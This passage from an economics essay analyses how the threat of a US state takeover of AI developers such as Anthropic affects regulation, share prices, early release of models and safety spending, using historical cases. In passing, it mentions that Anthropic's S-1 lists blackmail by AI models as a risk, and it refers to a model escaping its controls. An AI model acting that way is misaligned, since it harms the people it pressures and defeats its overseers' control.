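where r is the true cost of capital, s is the allowed return and λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how tightly the limit binds. With λ = 0.5, the utility in the example treats capital as if it cost 6%, and it buys too much of it. If the regulator set s below r, the company would not want to invest at all. The regulator therefore has to estimate the cost of capital closely, and it usually has to err on the high side to keep investment going. Jamaica's generous return was a way of buying commitment at the risk of this kind of waste. Later studies of American power plants disagreed about how large the bias is in practice.

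### Which protections could an AI developer use?

No regulator sets the price of Claude or ChatGPT, and competition limits what their developers can charge. The developers also sell abroad and use chips that many other firms would buy. By Spiller's criteria, they are less exposed than a water company to pressure for low prices. Their exposure comes from government orders to supply the state, stop exporting or delay a release, and some protections designed for price regulation don't apply to such orders.

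A right to a fair return would help a developer if the state ordered it to supply a model at a set price, but how much would depend on which costs counted. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on each of ten research projects and only one produces a valuable model. A 12% return on that project alone would give the owners $1.12 billion after they had spent $10 billion. In *Duquesne*, the Supreme Court warned against making investors bear the losses on failures without getting the gains on successes. A fair rule would therefore have to count the failures, and a regulator would have to judge which of them had been sensible attempts. Regulators and power companies fought over that question for nuclear plants, even though engineers had far more experience with those than anyone has with AI research.

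An asset base suits buildings better than models. At the rates of decline used earlier, $10 billion spent on a model would leave $1 billion on the books after one year and $100 million after two, while the same sum spent on a building would leave $7.7 billion after five. Auditors would also struggle with the chips, because a developer can use the same ones for training, research and serving customers. A larger obstacle is that a utility recovers its asset base from customers who have nowhere else to go, whereas an AI developer's customers would leave for a rival if it raised prices to cover past costs. Taxpayers would have to pay instead, and their money would reward developers for using as much computing as possible, which makes little sense for a government worried about how capable the models are becoming.

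Licences that the state can change only by consent look more promising, because nobody has to measure costs. Such a licence could specify when officials may delay a release, what they must show first and how long the delay may last. If Congress passed the testing law that Amodei called for in November, the law's limits on the regulator could affect investment as much as the tests. But a licence that is hard to change becomes outdated. Jamaica's lasted about 13 years in an industry that changed more slowly than AI does. A licence that fixed the procedure and the maximum delay would probably stay useful longer than one that fixed which tests a model must pass.

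Independent appeals have to be fast to be of much use to AI developers. The June export order lasted 18 days, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic took about seven months to reach a ruling from the appeals court in Washington. A power company that wins after seven months has lost little of its plant's 40-year life, but an AI developer may have replaced the disputed model by then. An appeal would protect the developer mainly if the court could suspend the order during the case, which judges are often reluctant to do when officials cite national security.

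## Have investors in AI developers priced in a takeover?

Share prices might reveal how much investors fear a takeover, because a developer with a firm licence and quick appeals should be worth more to them than one without. Share prices in Chile and Britain moved sharply when nationalization became more or less likely. The evidence for AI developers is much weaker. Anthropic was the first leading developer to list on its own, but it did so only on 19 November 2026, after that year's main clashes with the government. Its investors have clearly considered government interference, but no available price shows how likely they think a takeover is.

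### From takeover hazard to share price

Suppose a developer will earn a profit of $40 billion next year, its profits grow by 6% a year and its owners require a return of 10%. As before, the takeover hazard h and the compensation rate a together add h(1 − a) to the discount rate r. With a profit π that grows at a rate g, the firm is worth

V = π / (r − g + h(1 − a)).

Without takeover risk, this comes to $40 billion divided by 4%, or $1 trillion. If the hazard is 5% a year and the owners would lose 60% of the firm's value in a takeover, the discount rate rises by three points to 7%, and the value falls by 43% to $571 billion. The table shows how the loss depends on compensation at the same 5% hazard.

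| Share of value the state pays | Points added to the discount rate | Fall in the firm's value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 56% |
| 40% | 3 | 43% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 11% |
| 100% | 0 | None |

If profits didn't grow, the same three points would cut the value by only 23%. The example also assumes that the danger never passes. If the 5% hazard lasted five years and then disappeared, the firm would lose about 13% of its value.

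The fall in the firm's value also depends on what the state pays 40% of. The table uses the market value, which the threat has already lowered, so the owners would get about $229 billion in an immediate takeover. If a court ordered the state to pay 40% of what the firm would have been worth without the threat, the owners would get $400 billion, and the firm's value today would fall by 33% instead of 43%.

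A share price depends on the hazard h and the compensation a only through the product h(1 − a), so it can't be used to estimate them separately. The developer would be worth $571 billion if investors expected a 3% hazard with no compensation, a 5% hazard with 40% compensation or a 30% hazard with 90% compensation. The chance of a takeover within five years would be 14%, 22% or 78%, respectively. Owners who care only about money would make the same investments in all three cases, but the differences matter greatly to anyone who cares who controls the models. The price alone can't even establish that investors fear a takeover, since the firm would be worth the same if they expected no takeover and growth of 3%.

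### How share prices have reacted to nationalization

Changes in a share's price are more informative than its level. An event study measures how far the price moves when news arrives, then subtracts the movement expected from changes in the wider market. If the news changes only the chance of a takeover, the remainder measures the change in expected losses.

The most dramatic example is Chile, where Salvador Allende, a socialist who planned to nationalize mines, banks and large companies, narrowly won the presidential election of September 1970. General Augusto Pinochet overthrew him in September 1973. Girardi and Bowles (2018), in *Institution Shocks and Economic Outcomes*, found that shares on the Santiago stock exchange fell by about 22% on the first trading day after the election and rose by about 80% on the first after the coup.

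The 22% fall probably understates the loss investors expected under Allende, because they had already thought his victory possible. If they had put its chance at one in three, a 22% fall would mean that shares were worth about 30% less under Allende than under his rivals. Some doubt also remained after the vote, because Chile's Congress still had to confirm him. The 80% rise means that shares had been trading at about 56% of their price after the coup, a discount of 44%. That is close to the discount in the valuation example, but the coup also changed much else besides the risk of expropriation, as the new regime crushed the trade unions and freed prices. The whole market moved at once, so there was no group of unaffected Chilean firms to compare with.

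*Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) studied companies that had lost property to foreign governments and stood to get it back if a US-backed coup succeeded. It identified from declassified documents when American officials had secretly authorized the coups. A fully nationalized company's shares rose about 9% more than expected in the four days after an authorization, and more than 13% over 16 days. The secret authorizations accounted for more of the total gain than the coups themselves. Plans against Cuba, which were widely known and badly executed, had no such effect.

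Someone who knew about the plans was apparently trading on them. The share price of a listed AI developer might likewise fall before officials announced a takeover, so a study that started on the day of the announcement would miss part of the loss. But the companies in this study had already had property seized, so their share price gains reflect investors' hope of recovering it rather than fear of losing it.

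The British case is closer to the position of an American developer, because the owners could go to court and the government had not yet taken anything. In its 2017 manifesto, the Labour Party promised to bring water companies, energy networks and Royal Mail into public ownership. Labour lost the June election but did much better than expected, and shares in Severn Trent and United Utilities, two large listed water companies, lost roughly a third of their value by early 2018. Interest rates were rising at the same time and the water regulator was preparing to cut the companies' allowed returns, so Labour's plans explain at most part of the fall.

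Labour later said that Parliament would set the price and that the state would pay in government bonds. Investors had reason to expect less than market value. National Grid and SSE moved the ownership of some British businesses abroad, reportedly to gain the protection of investment treaties.

The Conservatives then won a large majority in the election of 12 December 2019, which ended the threat overnight. Shares in several utilities rose by between 5% and 10% the next day, while the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies that do much of their business in Britain, rose by about 3.4%. If a utility gained 8%, its price before the election had included an expected loss of about 4.3% from a Labour victory, after allowing for the rise in the index. This could mean a 14% chance of losing 30% of the company's value, or a 7% chance of losing 60%. Opinion polls and betting odds could narrow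 down the chance of a Labour government, so the British figures are better evidence of expected compensation than most share prices are. But the election also removed the risk of stricter price regulation under Labour, so some of the 4.3% was unrelated to ownership.

### What Anthropic told investors about the state

American companies that sell shares to the public must describe their main risks in a registration statement, known as an S-1. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. The risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), compared with 38 pages in the S-1 of SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI.

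Much of what Anthropic wrote about the government concerns their two clashes in 2026. In an earlier draft seen by Reuters, Anthropic listed Trump's February order to federal agencies, the Pentagon's designation and the June export restrictions, and warned that similar actions could follow, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Government agencies provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so losing them as customers would barely affect its value. Anthropic also warned that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or drop purchases, or to ask for extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

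According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic also told investors that it could face "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety. KSAT also quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious accident involving any company's frontier model could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", so Anthropic's own good conduct would offer little protection in that case.

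Accounts of the S-1 differ on whether it covers nationalization. Nolan puts "possible nationalization" in a heading about the political risks that Anthropic described. Keith Porcaro, writing two weeks later, thought the S-1 might have left out a seizure of control, which he argued could cost the state far less than the company's market value (Porcaro, 2026, *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*). Both could be right, because a company can mention nationalization without discussing the seizure of the few shares that control it. Two other accounts didn't include a takeover among the risks they highlighted. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) picked out existential risk, blackmail by AI models and computing commitments, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* chose a similar list.

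A mention of nationalization in Anthropic's S-1 would not show that the company thinks it likely. Companies disclose even remote risks because shareholders can sue if a company leaves out a risk it knew about, and adding another takes little effort. They rarely attach probabilities. But because the S-1 describes the government's earlier actions, buyers of the shares can't plausibly say they didn't know about them.

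### Anthropic's value during its disputes with the government

An ordinary event study of the February and June actions isn't possible because Anthropic's shares weren't trading. Prices in private funding rounds are a rough substitute. In February, shortly before Hegseth issued his ultimatum threatening to force the company to change its product, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. By late May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), it had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, about two and a half times the February figure.

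The June export order didn't stop the rise either. The software analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) anyone betting on these companies should have expected the government to intervene. In August, six of Anthropic's backers expected it to list at a valuation of $2 trillion or more (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch*). The estimate was still as high as $2 trillion in early October, just after Trump told TIME he might take shares in the AI companies.

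Rapid growth could easily have hidden a loss from political risk. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion in July, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Suppose investors would have valued the company at $1.2 trillion in May without the Pentagon dispute. The dispute would then have cost its owners 20%, even though the valuation more than doubled. The Next Web noted that even $2 trillion was a lower multiple of revenue than that of comparable AI companies. A discount for political risk would produce that gap, but so would doubts that the growth would last.

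Buyers lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value in October and November, but the reported reasons had little to do with a takeover. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* describes a drop to $1.4–1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed investors on its finances, and then to $1.2–1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.4% on 5 November. The Democrats had won the midterm elections two days earlier. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), a CBS report, says investors were worried about both a Democratic crackdown on AI and the debt behind new data centres. A crackdown might mean limits on data centres or stricter rules for models, and Trump can veto any bill on public ownership until January 2029, so the fall isn't good evidence that investors expected nationalization.

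Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70–78 it had planned. They opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17. The closing price valued the company at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including the shares and options promised to employees and others. If that $1.8 trillion reflected the 43% discount from the valuation example, Anthropic would be worth about $3.2 trillion without the threat of a takeover. Few investors seem to believe that, and their public statements fit a discount of a few percent better.

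The first-day price was also a poor measure of how investors judged the risk of a state takeover. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that, by the end of the year, index funds will have bought up to 30% of the shares offered. These funds buy whatever is in the index, however risky it is. An analyst quoted in the same article thought some other buyers were simply afraid of missing out.

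### When government interest is good news

Investors may also treat government interest as a sign that a company's technology is valuable, which would raise the company's price while the risk of a takeover lowered it. Suppose they think a developer is equally likely to be worth $1 trillion or $2 trillion, and value it at $1.5 trillion. Officials then restrict its best model, which they would do only if the model were powerful. Investors conclude that the company would be worth $2 trillion if the state left it alone, but they now expect to lose a quarter of that to the state. The price stays at $1.5 trillion. An event study would find no effect, even though the threat had cost the owners $500 billion.

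This could have happened in June, when the export order covered only Anthropic's two strongest models. Pentagon officials sent a similar message in February, when they threatened to compel the company because they wanted its product. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, found that some investors held opposite views of what the February dispute meant for them.

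The problem was smaller in the British case, because Labour had chosen whole industries and investors learned nothing new from its manifesto about the quality of any one company's pipes. A proposal that covered every AI developer, such as Sanders's tax in shares, would therefore be a better test than an order against one company. The test would still need other technology companies for comparison, and many of them sell chips or computing to the developers or own shares in them, so the proposal could affect their share prices too.

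Those shareholders' stock prices can't serve as a proxy for Anthropic's value either. Suppose a company worth $4 trillion owned a tenth of Anthropic in late May. If Anthropic had lost 43% of its value, the shareholder would have lost about 1% of its own, and large companies often gain or lose that much on an ordinary day.

### Do bond yields or prediction markets help?

Anthropic has also borrowed money, and lenders charge more when they think they might not get it back. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, the company's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its junior debt, repaid after its other debts, trades at a yield of around 8.5%. If American government bonds of the same length paid 4.5%, the extra four points would compensate lenders for all the risks of lending to Anthropic. If those four points only covered expected default losses,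 and lenders expected to lose 60% of their money in a default, they would imply a 6.7% chance of default each year.

That 6.7% is more like an upper limit than an estimate, because it covers every way Anthropic might fail to pay and lenders normally want something extra for taking risks. Nationalization would not necessarily hurt lenders either. When the American government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008, shareholders lost most of what they still had, but bondholders got their money back in full. A state that owned Anthropic might be a more reliable borrower than Anthropic is now. The yield is therefore better evidence about events that would cut off the company's income, such as a long export ban, than about the state buying or seizing its shares.

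A prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, could supply the missing probability. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the state nationalizes Anthropic by the end of 2028 rises from 5 to 10 cents on a day when Anthropic's shares fall 2% more than the market. If a five-point rise in the chance of a takeover lowers the shares by 2%, investors expect to lose about 40% of their money in a takeover. The share price alone can't separate the chance of a takeover from the compensation investors expect. The calculation works only if the day's news didn't also change what investors thought of the technology.

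Traders have already used prediction markets to value Anthropic. Thezvi estimated from them that its third-quarter revenue figures lowered the company's value by about 4%. But there doesn't appear to be an actively traded market on the nationalization of an American AI developer. A market with few traders would be of limited use anyway, because small bets can move the price, which makes it hard to tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance.

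Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers will be able to use daily prices for the first time to study the next government action, but they will detect only large effects. On its first day of trading, the share fell 13% between the opening and the close, while the Nasdaq fell 2.3%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. If its daily movements settle at around 5%, a fall of 2% or 3% after a hostile speech would look like normal variation. A lasting rise of one percentage point in the yearly hazard, with no compensation, would cut the value in the example by 20%, which would be easy to detect. A one-off threat that added one point to the chance of losing everything would cut it by only 1%.

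## Do owners who expect a takeover take value out early?

Owners who fear a takeover can try to take value out of a firm before the state takes control. A landowner can fell trees early, an oil company can pump faster, and a bank can sell its foreign subsidiaries. The evidence that owners do this is fairly good for timber and for moves abroad and mixed for oil, and there is none yet for AI developers.

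### Why a takeover threat works like impatience

Suppose a developer has finished a model that would earn $100 million if released now. Another year of testing and improvement would raise that to $115 million. At a 10% discount rate, $115 million in a year is worth $104.5 million today, so the developer waits.

Suppose there is a chance h that the state takes the model during that year and pays nothing. Waiting is then worth (1 − h) × $104.5 million, which is less than $100 million once h exceeds about 4.3%. At that risk, the owners act as if they required a return of 15% a year instead of 10%. Compensation raises this threshold. If the state paid half of the model's value, the developer would wait unless the risk exceeded 8.7%, and if it paid 90%, the threshold would be about 43%.

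The threshold is the same if the earnings arrive over several years, because a constant risk of takeover after release reduces the value of releasing now and of waiting by the same proportion. Waiting is worse only because it adds a year in which the state could take over. If the state took only models that were already on the market, the year of testing would add no risk of takeover and the developer would have no reason to hurry.

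### Pumping oil before the state takes it

In 1975, the economist Ngo Van Long modeled this problem for the owner of a mine or oil field that the state might nationalize at an unknown date. The threat makes the owner extract faster at first and run out sooner, unless the state takes over before then.

For example, suppose competing companies own 100 million barrels of oil that cost nothing to extract, and sell them over two years. The price each year is $100 minus $1 for every million barrels sold that year. Companies keep oil for the second year only if the price rises enough to cover interest and the risk of losing the oil. At 10% interest and no risk, they sell 52 million barrels in the first year and 48 million in the second. If there is a 30% risk that the state will seize the oil without compensation between the two years, the second-year price has to be 57% higher than the first, so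 they sell 61 million barrels in the first year and keep 39 million.

Economists later showed that Long's result depends on the owner having somewhere safer to put the money. Suppose a barrel sells for $50 now or $55 next year, and there is a 30% chance that by then the state will seize everything the owner has, including bank deposits. If the owner sells now and banks the $50, it grows to $55, and the owner keeps $38.50 on average. Leaving the barrel in the ground gives the same $38.50, so the owner has no reason to pump faster. Instead, owners in this position save too little.

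### Why threatened countries lose forests but keep their oil

*Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources* describes Long's prediction as the conventional wisdom since 1975, but calls the evidence mixed. Much of the doubt comes from *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon, 1997), which tested the idea on forests and oil. Bohn and Deacon scored how secure ownership was in each country using its type of government and its record of revolutions, constitutional changes and similar events. They weighted each factor by how strongly it predicted investment in the whole economy, and compared countries whose scores differed by one standard deviation, a fairly typical gap.

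Among 71 countries between 1980 and 1985, those with less secure ownership lost forest faster. The difference in ownership security was associated with a difference of about 2.3% in the change in forest cover, roughly half the average change. This estimate is fragile, because a method that gives less weight to unusual countries halved it and left it statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The relationship was the opposite for oil, where less secure countries drilled and pumped less. The same gap in security was associated with a difference of about 46% in the number of wells drilled and 25% in the share of known reserves pumped each year.

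Bohn and Deacon explain the contrast by how much an owner has to invest before extracting anything. Clearing a forest takes little more than labour, but extracting oil takes wells, pumps and pipelines. Suppose new pumps cost $100 million and would add $30 million a year to profits for five years, after allowing for the oil they use up. At a 10% discount rate those profits are worth $114 million, so the company buys the pumps. If there is also a 5% chance each year of a takeover without compensation, the profits are worth only $99 million, so it doesn't. The same risk would make the company pump faster from wells it had already equipped, since it might lose any oil left in the ground.

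A new threat should therefore raise output at first and lower it later, as equipment wears out and nobody replaces it. Bohn and Deacon found some signs of this when they studied 25 countries separately. In Iran, Iraq and Oman, where ownership was insecure and conditions changed often, companies pumped oil faster when the risk rose. In West Germany, Mexico, Peru and Turkey they pumped more slowly, and in the other 18 countries there was no clear link.

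Bohn and Deacon also tested the parts of their score separately. Oil production was faster in democracies, but also in countries with more political assassinations and guerrilla warfare. They suggest that the type of government determines how secure the equipment is, while companies take violence as a sign that they may lose the reserves. They accept that other explanations are possible.

The oil results have the usual weakness of comparisons between whole countries, and they also do not account for who owned the oil. By the late 1970s, state companies were already pumping the oil in many producing countries, and a state company faces no risk of nationalization. The journal version, Deacon and Bohn (2000), still reports important effects on both forests and petroleum. The evidence for less drilling is stronger than the evidence for faster pumping, which comes from three countries and from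 the link with political violence.

### Building and felling early to escape a restriction

Owners can also act early to make a takeover less likely. A government that needs land does best to take empty plots before built ones, but if it doesn't pay for the empty plots, owners have a reason to build too soon (Innes 1997, *Takings, Compensation, and Equal Treatment for Owners of Developed and Undeveloped Property*).

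Suppose a landowner can build a house worth $100,000 now, or wait a year and build a better one worth $109,000 in today's money. If there is a 10% chance that the state takes an empty plot without paying, and no chance that it takes a built one, waiting is worth only about $98,000, so the owner builds now. Innes shows that suitable compensation removes this incentive to build early. So does treating owners who have built the same as owners who have not. In the example, if owners who had built also faced a 10% loss, perhaps through a tax, building now would be worth $90,000 and the owner would do better to wait.

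The best evidence of early extraction comes from pine forests in North Carolina. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to harm a protected species, and officials and courts came to count habitat damage as harm. The red-cockaded woodpecker, a protected bird, nests in old pines. Until the birds settled on private land, the owner could legally cut everything. Afterwards, the owner had to keep 60 to 300 acres of forest for each colony, which could mean giving up timber worth $30,000 to $200,000 without compensation.

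Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, predicted that an owner would cut early if

p(B − A) > C,

where p is the chance that the birds settle and officials find them, B the value of the timber, A what the land could still earn under the restrictions, and C the cost of cutting before the best time. With timber worth $100,000, $10,000 of income from raking pine straw for garden mulch, and a $5,000 cost of cutting early, the owner cuts if the risk exceeds about 5.6%.

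Lueck and Michael tested this on 1,199 private forest plots that the US Forest Service surveyed in the mid-1980s and again about five years later, using the number of nearby woodpecker colonies to measure the risk. The chance that an owner cut a 50-year-old stand between the surveys was 44% with no colonies within 15 miles and 51% with 171. Going from few colonies to many lowered the average age of felled trees by 2.5 to 3.3 years. They doubt that every owner cut slightly earlier. If a tenth of owners had switched from cutting at 70 years to cutting at 40, the average would have fallen by about as much. One landowner, Ben Cone, shortened his rotation from 80 years to 40.

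The result was not statistically significant when Lueck and Michael counted only colonies within five miles, perhaps because some plots that close to a colony already had birds and their owners could no longer cut. The commercial loss was small, since owners who care only about timber cut southern pine at 30 to 35 years anyway. Most of the harm was to the woodpeckers. Lueck and Michael estimate that in the Sandhills, the birds' main region in the state, owners felled extra forest that could have supported 21 to 67 colonies. Private land there had only 84 colonies in the early 1980s.

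The effect did not last. A later paper, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2004), found little sign of early cutting in North Carolina in the 1990s. In 1992 the government drafted rules that halved the acreage owners had to protect, and from 1995 it let them agree to look after a fixed number of birds in return for no further restrictions. These changes may explain the drop, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. In the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, the act led to less cutting. Timber companies there bought the right to cut but did not control the land, so they couldn't rush to fell the trees.

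The later paper also considers a risk that rises as the trees age, because the birds prefer old forest. This leads owners to fell even earlier. A developer is in a similar position if reaching a certain level of capability triggers a takeover, because the risk rises as its models improve.

### Moving assets out of reach

An owner who can't use up an asset quickly may be able to move it. In 1981 France's new Socialist government was preparing to nationalize Paribas, a bank with business in 40 countries. According to The Spectator (1981), its chairman, Pierre Moussa, asked the finance minister, Jacques Delors, to leave the foreign business in private hands. He argued that Saudi Arabia and Brazil would be hostile to a state-owned Paribas, and that an American oil company could cancel an important contract. The cabinet decided to nationalize the whole bank, including the foreign business.

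Multinational Monitor (1981) reported that Moussa had meanwhile moved almost $200 million of foreign assets from the French parent to its Swiss subsidiary. In October Pargesa, a Swiss finance company whose backers included firms part-owned by Paribas, offered $420 million for the subsidiary. Delors made Moussa announce that Paribas opposed the bid. But by then other Paribas subsidiaries held the shares, and Pargesa bought 60%. In December a group of senators called for an inquiry into how Paribas had kept part of its assets out of the nationalization (Dumont, Beaudeau and colleagues, 1981, *Proposition de résolution tendant à la création d'une commission d'enquête*).

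Accounts differ on when Paribas sold its Swiss and Belgian subsidiaries. *Compagnie Financiere de Paribas*, a company history, puts the sale before the Socialists won the presidency in May 1981. *Pargesa Holding SA*, a note from the French national library (BnF), says Pargesa was created in 1982 to receive those assets. The magazine reports from late 1981 are probably the better guide, because they were written at the time. The company history also says that Paribas had moved capital into new ventures in Spain, Italy, West Germany and England before an election in the late 1970s, which the left then lost. Fear of a possible takeover was therefore enough to make the bank move capital abroad.

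The sale took value out of Paribas only if Pargesa paid less than the shares were worth, which the reports don't establish. An underpayment would have transferred value from the future state owner to Pargesa's backers. The state also lost control of the Swiss and Belgian businesses, which may have mattered more to Moussa than the price.

In 2019, the British network companies SSE and National Grid moved the ownership of their networks abroad, but not the networks themselves. Less than three weeks before the election that could have brought Labour to power, SSE transferred the shares in its electricity networks to a new Swiss holding company and said that this brought no profit or tax advantage, according to Reuters. National Grid set up holding companies in Luxembourg and Hong Kong to protect its shareholders, and said that this brought the company no financial benefit, according to a statement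 quoted in Powell's *UK Grid Dodges Labour Plans*.

The moves could not prevent nationalization, as City AM's *National Grid and SSE shift to overseas ownership* pointed out, but Britain had investment treaties with the places the companies chose. *UK Nationalisation*, a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, said that investors based in treaty countries would probably have the best chance of compensation if the state paid less than full market value. *Drastic action shows how worried electricity giants are about Labour’s nationalisation plans* (Chapman, 2019) described the aim as making Labour pay full price. SSE called the Swiss company an additional safeguard that it did not expect to need, according to The Energyst's *Utilities take evasive action against nationalisation*.

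In the valuation model used earlier, this strategy raises the compensation rate a but does not change the takeover hazard h. Suppose a network company is worth £10 billion and the hazard is 5% a year. If a treaty raised expected compensation from 60% to 90% of the company's value, the owners' expected yearly loss would fall from £200 million to £50 million. A holding company costs little by comparison, so even owners who thought a takeover unlikely would have good reason to set one up. Labour lost the election, so no tribunal ever tested the protection.

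### Existing models and new ones

A finished AI model is like a well that is already pumping. Its cost is sunk, and the threat of a takeover gives the owners a reason to sell sooner. A new frontier model is like an undrilled field, because the company must pay for chips, staff and electricity before it earns anything. The theory therefore predicts earlier releases of existing models and less spending on new ones. The first effect would probably be short-lived. The trees in North Carolina had been growing for decades, but a model loses its lead within months, so a developer can bring forward only the earnings from models it has not yet released.

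Early release also protects owners less than early felling did. Landowners who cut their pines removed the risk, because the woodpeckers then had no reason to come. A developer that releases a model still has the weights, which the state can take. The release may even draw officials' attention, as the June 2026 export directive covered two models that Anthropic was already selling. Publishing the weights for anyone to download would be closer to felling the trees, because the state could no longer gain exclusive control of the model, but the developer would give up much of its income.

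Selling sooner helps the owners only if the money ends up somewhere safer, as in the bank deposit example, because a state that takes over the whole company gets its cash too. The owners would gain if they paid the cash out to themselves as dividends, or if the state compensated them more fully for cash than for models, which is plausible because cash is easier to value. Anthropic has little room for dividends, given its recent operating loss and computing commitments. A developer could also raise prices now instead of charging less to win customers it might not keep, but that would be hard while rivals were competing for the same customers.

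Selling shares, by contrast, passes the takeover risk to someone else. If buyers fear a takeover as much as the owners do, the price already reflects that risk, so owners gain only if they are more worried than the buyers. In the earlier example of a firm worth $1 trillion without takeover risk, owners who expect a 5% hazard and 40% compensation value it at $571 billion, while buyers who expect the same compensation but only a 1% hazard would pay $870 billion. Owners take value out only when they sell their own shares, because the money from newly issued shares goes into the company, where the state could take it.

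An American developer would find it harder to copy SSE and National Grid, because many American investment treaties have exceptions for essential security, and Washington would probably act on that ground. Moving the models themselves abroad would be harder still, as the June export directive showed.

Present behaviour can't show whether AI owners are already taking value out early because they expect a takeover. Anthropic released new models in quick succession in late 2026 and listed its shares, but competition and its computing bills could explain both. Political pressure can also slow releases, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

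A better test would follow the North Carolina study and compare developers that face different levels of takeover risk. If a credible proposal covered only American companies, researchers could check whether those companies then shortened the time between finishing a model and releasing it, compared with developers elsewhere. They would need training end dates, which companies rarely publish, and enough releases to tell a real change from normal variation. The oil results suggest also looking at new orders for chips and data centres, since a developer that releases its current models faster might also be preparing to build fewer new ones.

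## What would happen to spending on safety?

Besides releasing models early, owners who fear a takeover can save money by spending less on safety. The firm keeps the savings, and the state may have to pay for the accidents. But the threat of a takeover can also make a firm spend more on safety. The effect depends on whether the benefits of safety spending arrive before or after the takeover, who pays for accidents afterwards, whether an accident could bring on a takeover, and whether the state pays more for a safer firm.

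Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on tests that would remove a 1% chance of a $1.2 billion accident. The tests avoid an expected loss of $12 million, so they are worth buying. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the state takes over before the accident would happen and inherits the liability. The owners then expect to save only 70% of $12 million, or $8.4 million, so they skip the tests, even though the accident would do as much harm as before. They would do the same at any takeover risk above about 17%.

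The prospect of a takeover would reduce spending most on safety work that is slow to produce benefits. A filter that stops customers from misusing a current model prevents harm within months, while research on controlling later models may take years to prevent any. At the earlier hazard of 7.1% a year, the chance of a takeover is about 3.5% within six months and 19% within three years. Suppose the filter and the research each cost $10 million and each avoid a $12 million loss, the filter after six months and the research after three years. Ignoring interest, the filter would be worth $11.6 million to the owners and the research $9.7 million, so they would fund only the filter.

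### Who pays for accidents

If the state buys a developer's shares, the company keeps its liabilities and the state bears them as the new owner. If the state takes only the model weights, the company still has to pay for harm its products did before then, so its owners keep a reason to prevent that harm. If the state instead compels the company to supply its model, the liability can be removed without any change of owner. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February, protects companies from damages for acts that result from complying with its orders. No court appears to have decided how far that protection would cover an AI model.

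Even without a takeover, a firm can't lose more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage. The utility treats any accident above $100 million as if it cost $100 million, so it may spend too little on safety or build a plant it shouldn't. In his model, a firm that is liable for all the harm it causes takes more care as its assets grow, and one with very few assets takes none.

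The threat of a takeover makes this worse because it reduces what the owners have to lose. In the earlier valuation example, a developer was worth $1 trillion without the threat and $571 billion with it. Suppose a safety measure costs $800 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $1 billion to society and to the owners of the unthreatened firm. It is worth only $571 million to the owners of the threatened firm, so they would not pay for it.

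Shavell found that a negligence rule, under which firms pay only if they failed to take reasonable care, gives them a stronger incentive to take care than a rule that makes them pay for every accident. Suppose a firm with $60 million of assets could cause $100 million of harm, and a $5 million precaution would cut the chance from 10% to 2%. If the firm had to pay for every accident, the precaution would save it 8% of $60 million, or $4.8 million, so it would skip the precaution. Under a negligence rule, the precaution would remove its whole expected liability of $6 million, so it would spend the $5 million. Amodei favours this kind of liability for AI, and thezvi quotes him with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But a 30% chance that the state inherits the liability would reduce the $6 million to $4.2 million, and the firm would again skip the precaution.

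*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that some firms that can't pay for the harm they cause take too much care, because they would otherwise lose the money they spend on precautions to victims in a bankruptcy. The paper argues that this can't happen when precautions only make accidents smaller, so it would not apply to a developer's plans for limiting the damage after a model escapes its controls.

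Insurance could bring the reward for safety forward. If a developer had to buy five years of cover in advance, and the tests cut the premium by $12 million, its owners would receive the full benefit before any takeover. But the insurer has to be able to tell how careful the firm is. Shavell notes that an insurer might not be able to tell how well a utility trains its reactor operators, in which case insurance weakens the incentive to take care. Judging whether a model will behave well in new situations is probably harder. Shavell adds in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005) that compulsory cover can also keep firms with few assets out of an activity they ought to be in.

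### Can the takeover price reward safety?

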